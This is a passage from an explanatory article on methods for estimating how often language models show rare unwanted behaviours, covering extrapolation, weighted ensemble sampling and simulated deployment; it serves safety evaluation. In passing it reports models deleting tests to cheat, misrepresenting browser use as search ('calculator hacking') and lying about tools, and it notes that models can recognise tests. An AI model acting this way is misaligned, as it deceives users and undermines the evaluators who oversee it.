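The evaluator measures the behavior's rate at values of α where the behavior is common enough to count, fits a line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the rate in the tested model. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the estimate at α = 1 is about 0.03%. But if the logarithm falls twice as fast beyond α = 0.7, the true rate is 0.001%.

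Theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. If a single choice between two tokens decides the behavior, its log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, which changes linearly with α. At low rates, ln p nearly equals the log-odds, so it is also close to linear. For longer answers, the line is an empirical pattern that could fail on another model or behavior.

On Qwen 3 4B, Logit Path Extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling to pick out harmful requests with which the model would comply at least once in 100,000 samples. It also did better than importance sampling. The model had never complied with any of the tested requests in 100 samples. The test does not show how accurate the estimated rates were. The method can miss behavior that takes a different form in the second model. In the cheating example, mixing in more of the second model would make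 deleted tests more common but might not affect the more frequent kind of cheating.

### Sampling only from the tested model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare behaviors without a second model. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones, ideally by how likely each is to end in the behavior. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, keeping each group's total weight the same.

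Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look suspicious. Together they have a weight of 0.01, and the others have a weight of 0.99. The evaluator resamples each group to 500 answers, so each suspicious answer has a weight of 0.01 / 500 = 0.00002. If 50 of the suspicious answers and none of the others end in the behavior, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.1%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however they group the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise. They tested the method on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 answers to one prompt. Their best grouping used the model's internal activity at first and the grader's score later, and was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the grader's score throughout was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, probably because the first few words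 reveal little about how a story will end.

The behavior's actual rate was 1.2 per 100,000, but even with the best grouping, estimates from separate runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of 2.0 per 100,000. Plain sampling would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, and the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues had one of 3.7. The savings they found therefore do not extend to every model and behavior.

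Sampling from the tested model also makes it easier to reuse samples when the definition of a behavior changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic text and reused the old samples. Importance sampling gave an estimate 58% too low, because they had tuned its second model to the narrower definition. The versions of their method that used internal activity were off by about 2% or less.

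Which method is best also depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared earlier methods on very small networks, for rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They scored an estimate q of a true rate p by

p / q - ln(p / q) - 1

One score for these estimates, where lower is better, penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets users choose the penalty for underestimates. Their own method generally did best when the score penalized both kinds of error about equally. When it penalized underestimates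 much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. An evaluator looking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer the older method.

### Simulating a deployment

The overall rate of a behavior in real use depends on what people ask, so OpenAI's Deployment Simulation estimates it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. A grader labels these responses, and the share that shows the behavior is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real responses, and the researchers compare the two rates. This comparison checks the forecast but not the grader, because its mistakes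 can affect both rates.

The main test covered 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026 and revised them in April, before looking at the outcomes. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error over all these forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

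For disallowed content, such as hate or harassment, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them and the existing tests for 7. Three of the existing tests' six misses were ties, because those tests found no extremist content in any of the models.

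The simulation did not clearly beat the simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4, but not on average. Among behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8 of 11. That comparison favors the simulation because it includes only cases where the no-change forecast was wrong by at least that factor. Nobody can select those cases before release.

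The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, not from changes in what users asked.

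Agents that use tools are hard to simulate realistically because their next step may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that evaluators want to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use. A third model, which tried to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the model imitating the tools lacked the extra information, this happened only 11.6% of the time. The simulated runs looked realistic with that information, but these results don't test whether the simulation can forecast a new agent's behavior.

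Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of traditional tests. But replaying conversations is still plain sampling, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### What each method needs and what it misses

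| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Access to the model's answers | Rates below about 3 / n |
| Top-ten line | Measurable rates on at least ten prompts | Rare prompts unlike those in the test |
| Importance sampling | Exact output probabilities and a second model | Forms of the behavior that are rare in the second model |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits from both models | Bends in the trend and forms that are rare in the second model |
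| Weighted ensemble | Control over generation and an early sign of the behavior | Cases with no early sign |
| Deployment Simulation | Recent conversations and realistic tools | Very rare behaviors and new kinds of use |

Evaluators can combine some of these methods. For example, Angell and colleagues propose using importance sampling to estimate the per-prompt rates needed for a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues, which mostly relied on the probability of one fixed answer. They tried a related forecast by randomly splitting 7,725 reworded requests and using 30% of them to predict the highest rates among the rest. The predictions were close, but rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split, which made the task easier than forecasting rates for entirely new requests.

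Outside evaluators of commercial models often see only the models' answers, so they have to rely on plain sampling, but they can still choose realistic prompts. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for behaviors associated with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the other behaviors they tested. Old chat logs contain few examples of the long tasks that agents now do.
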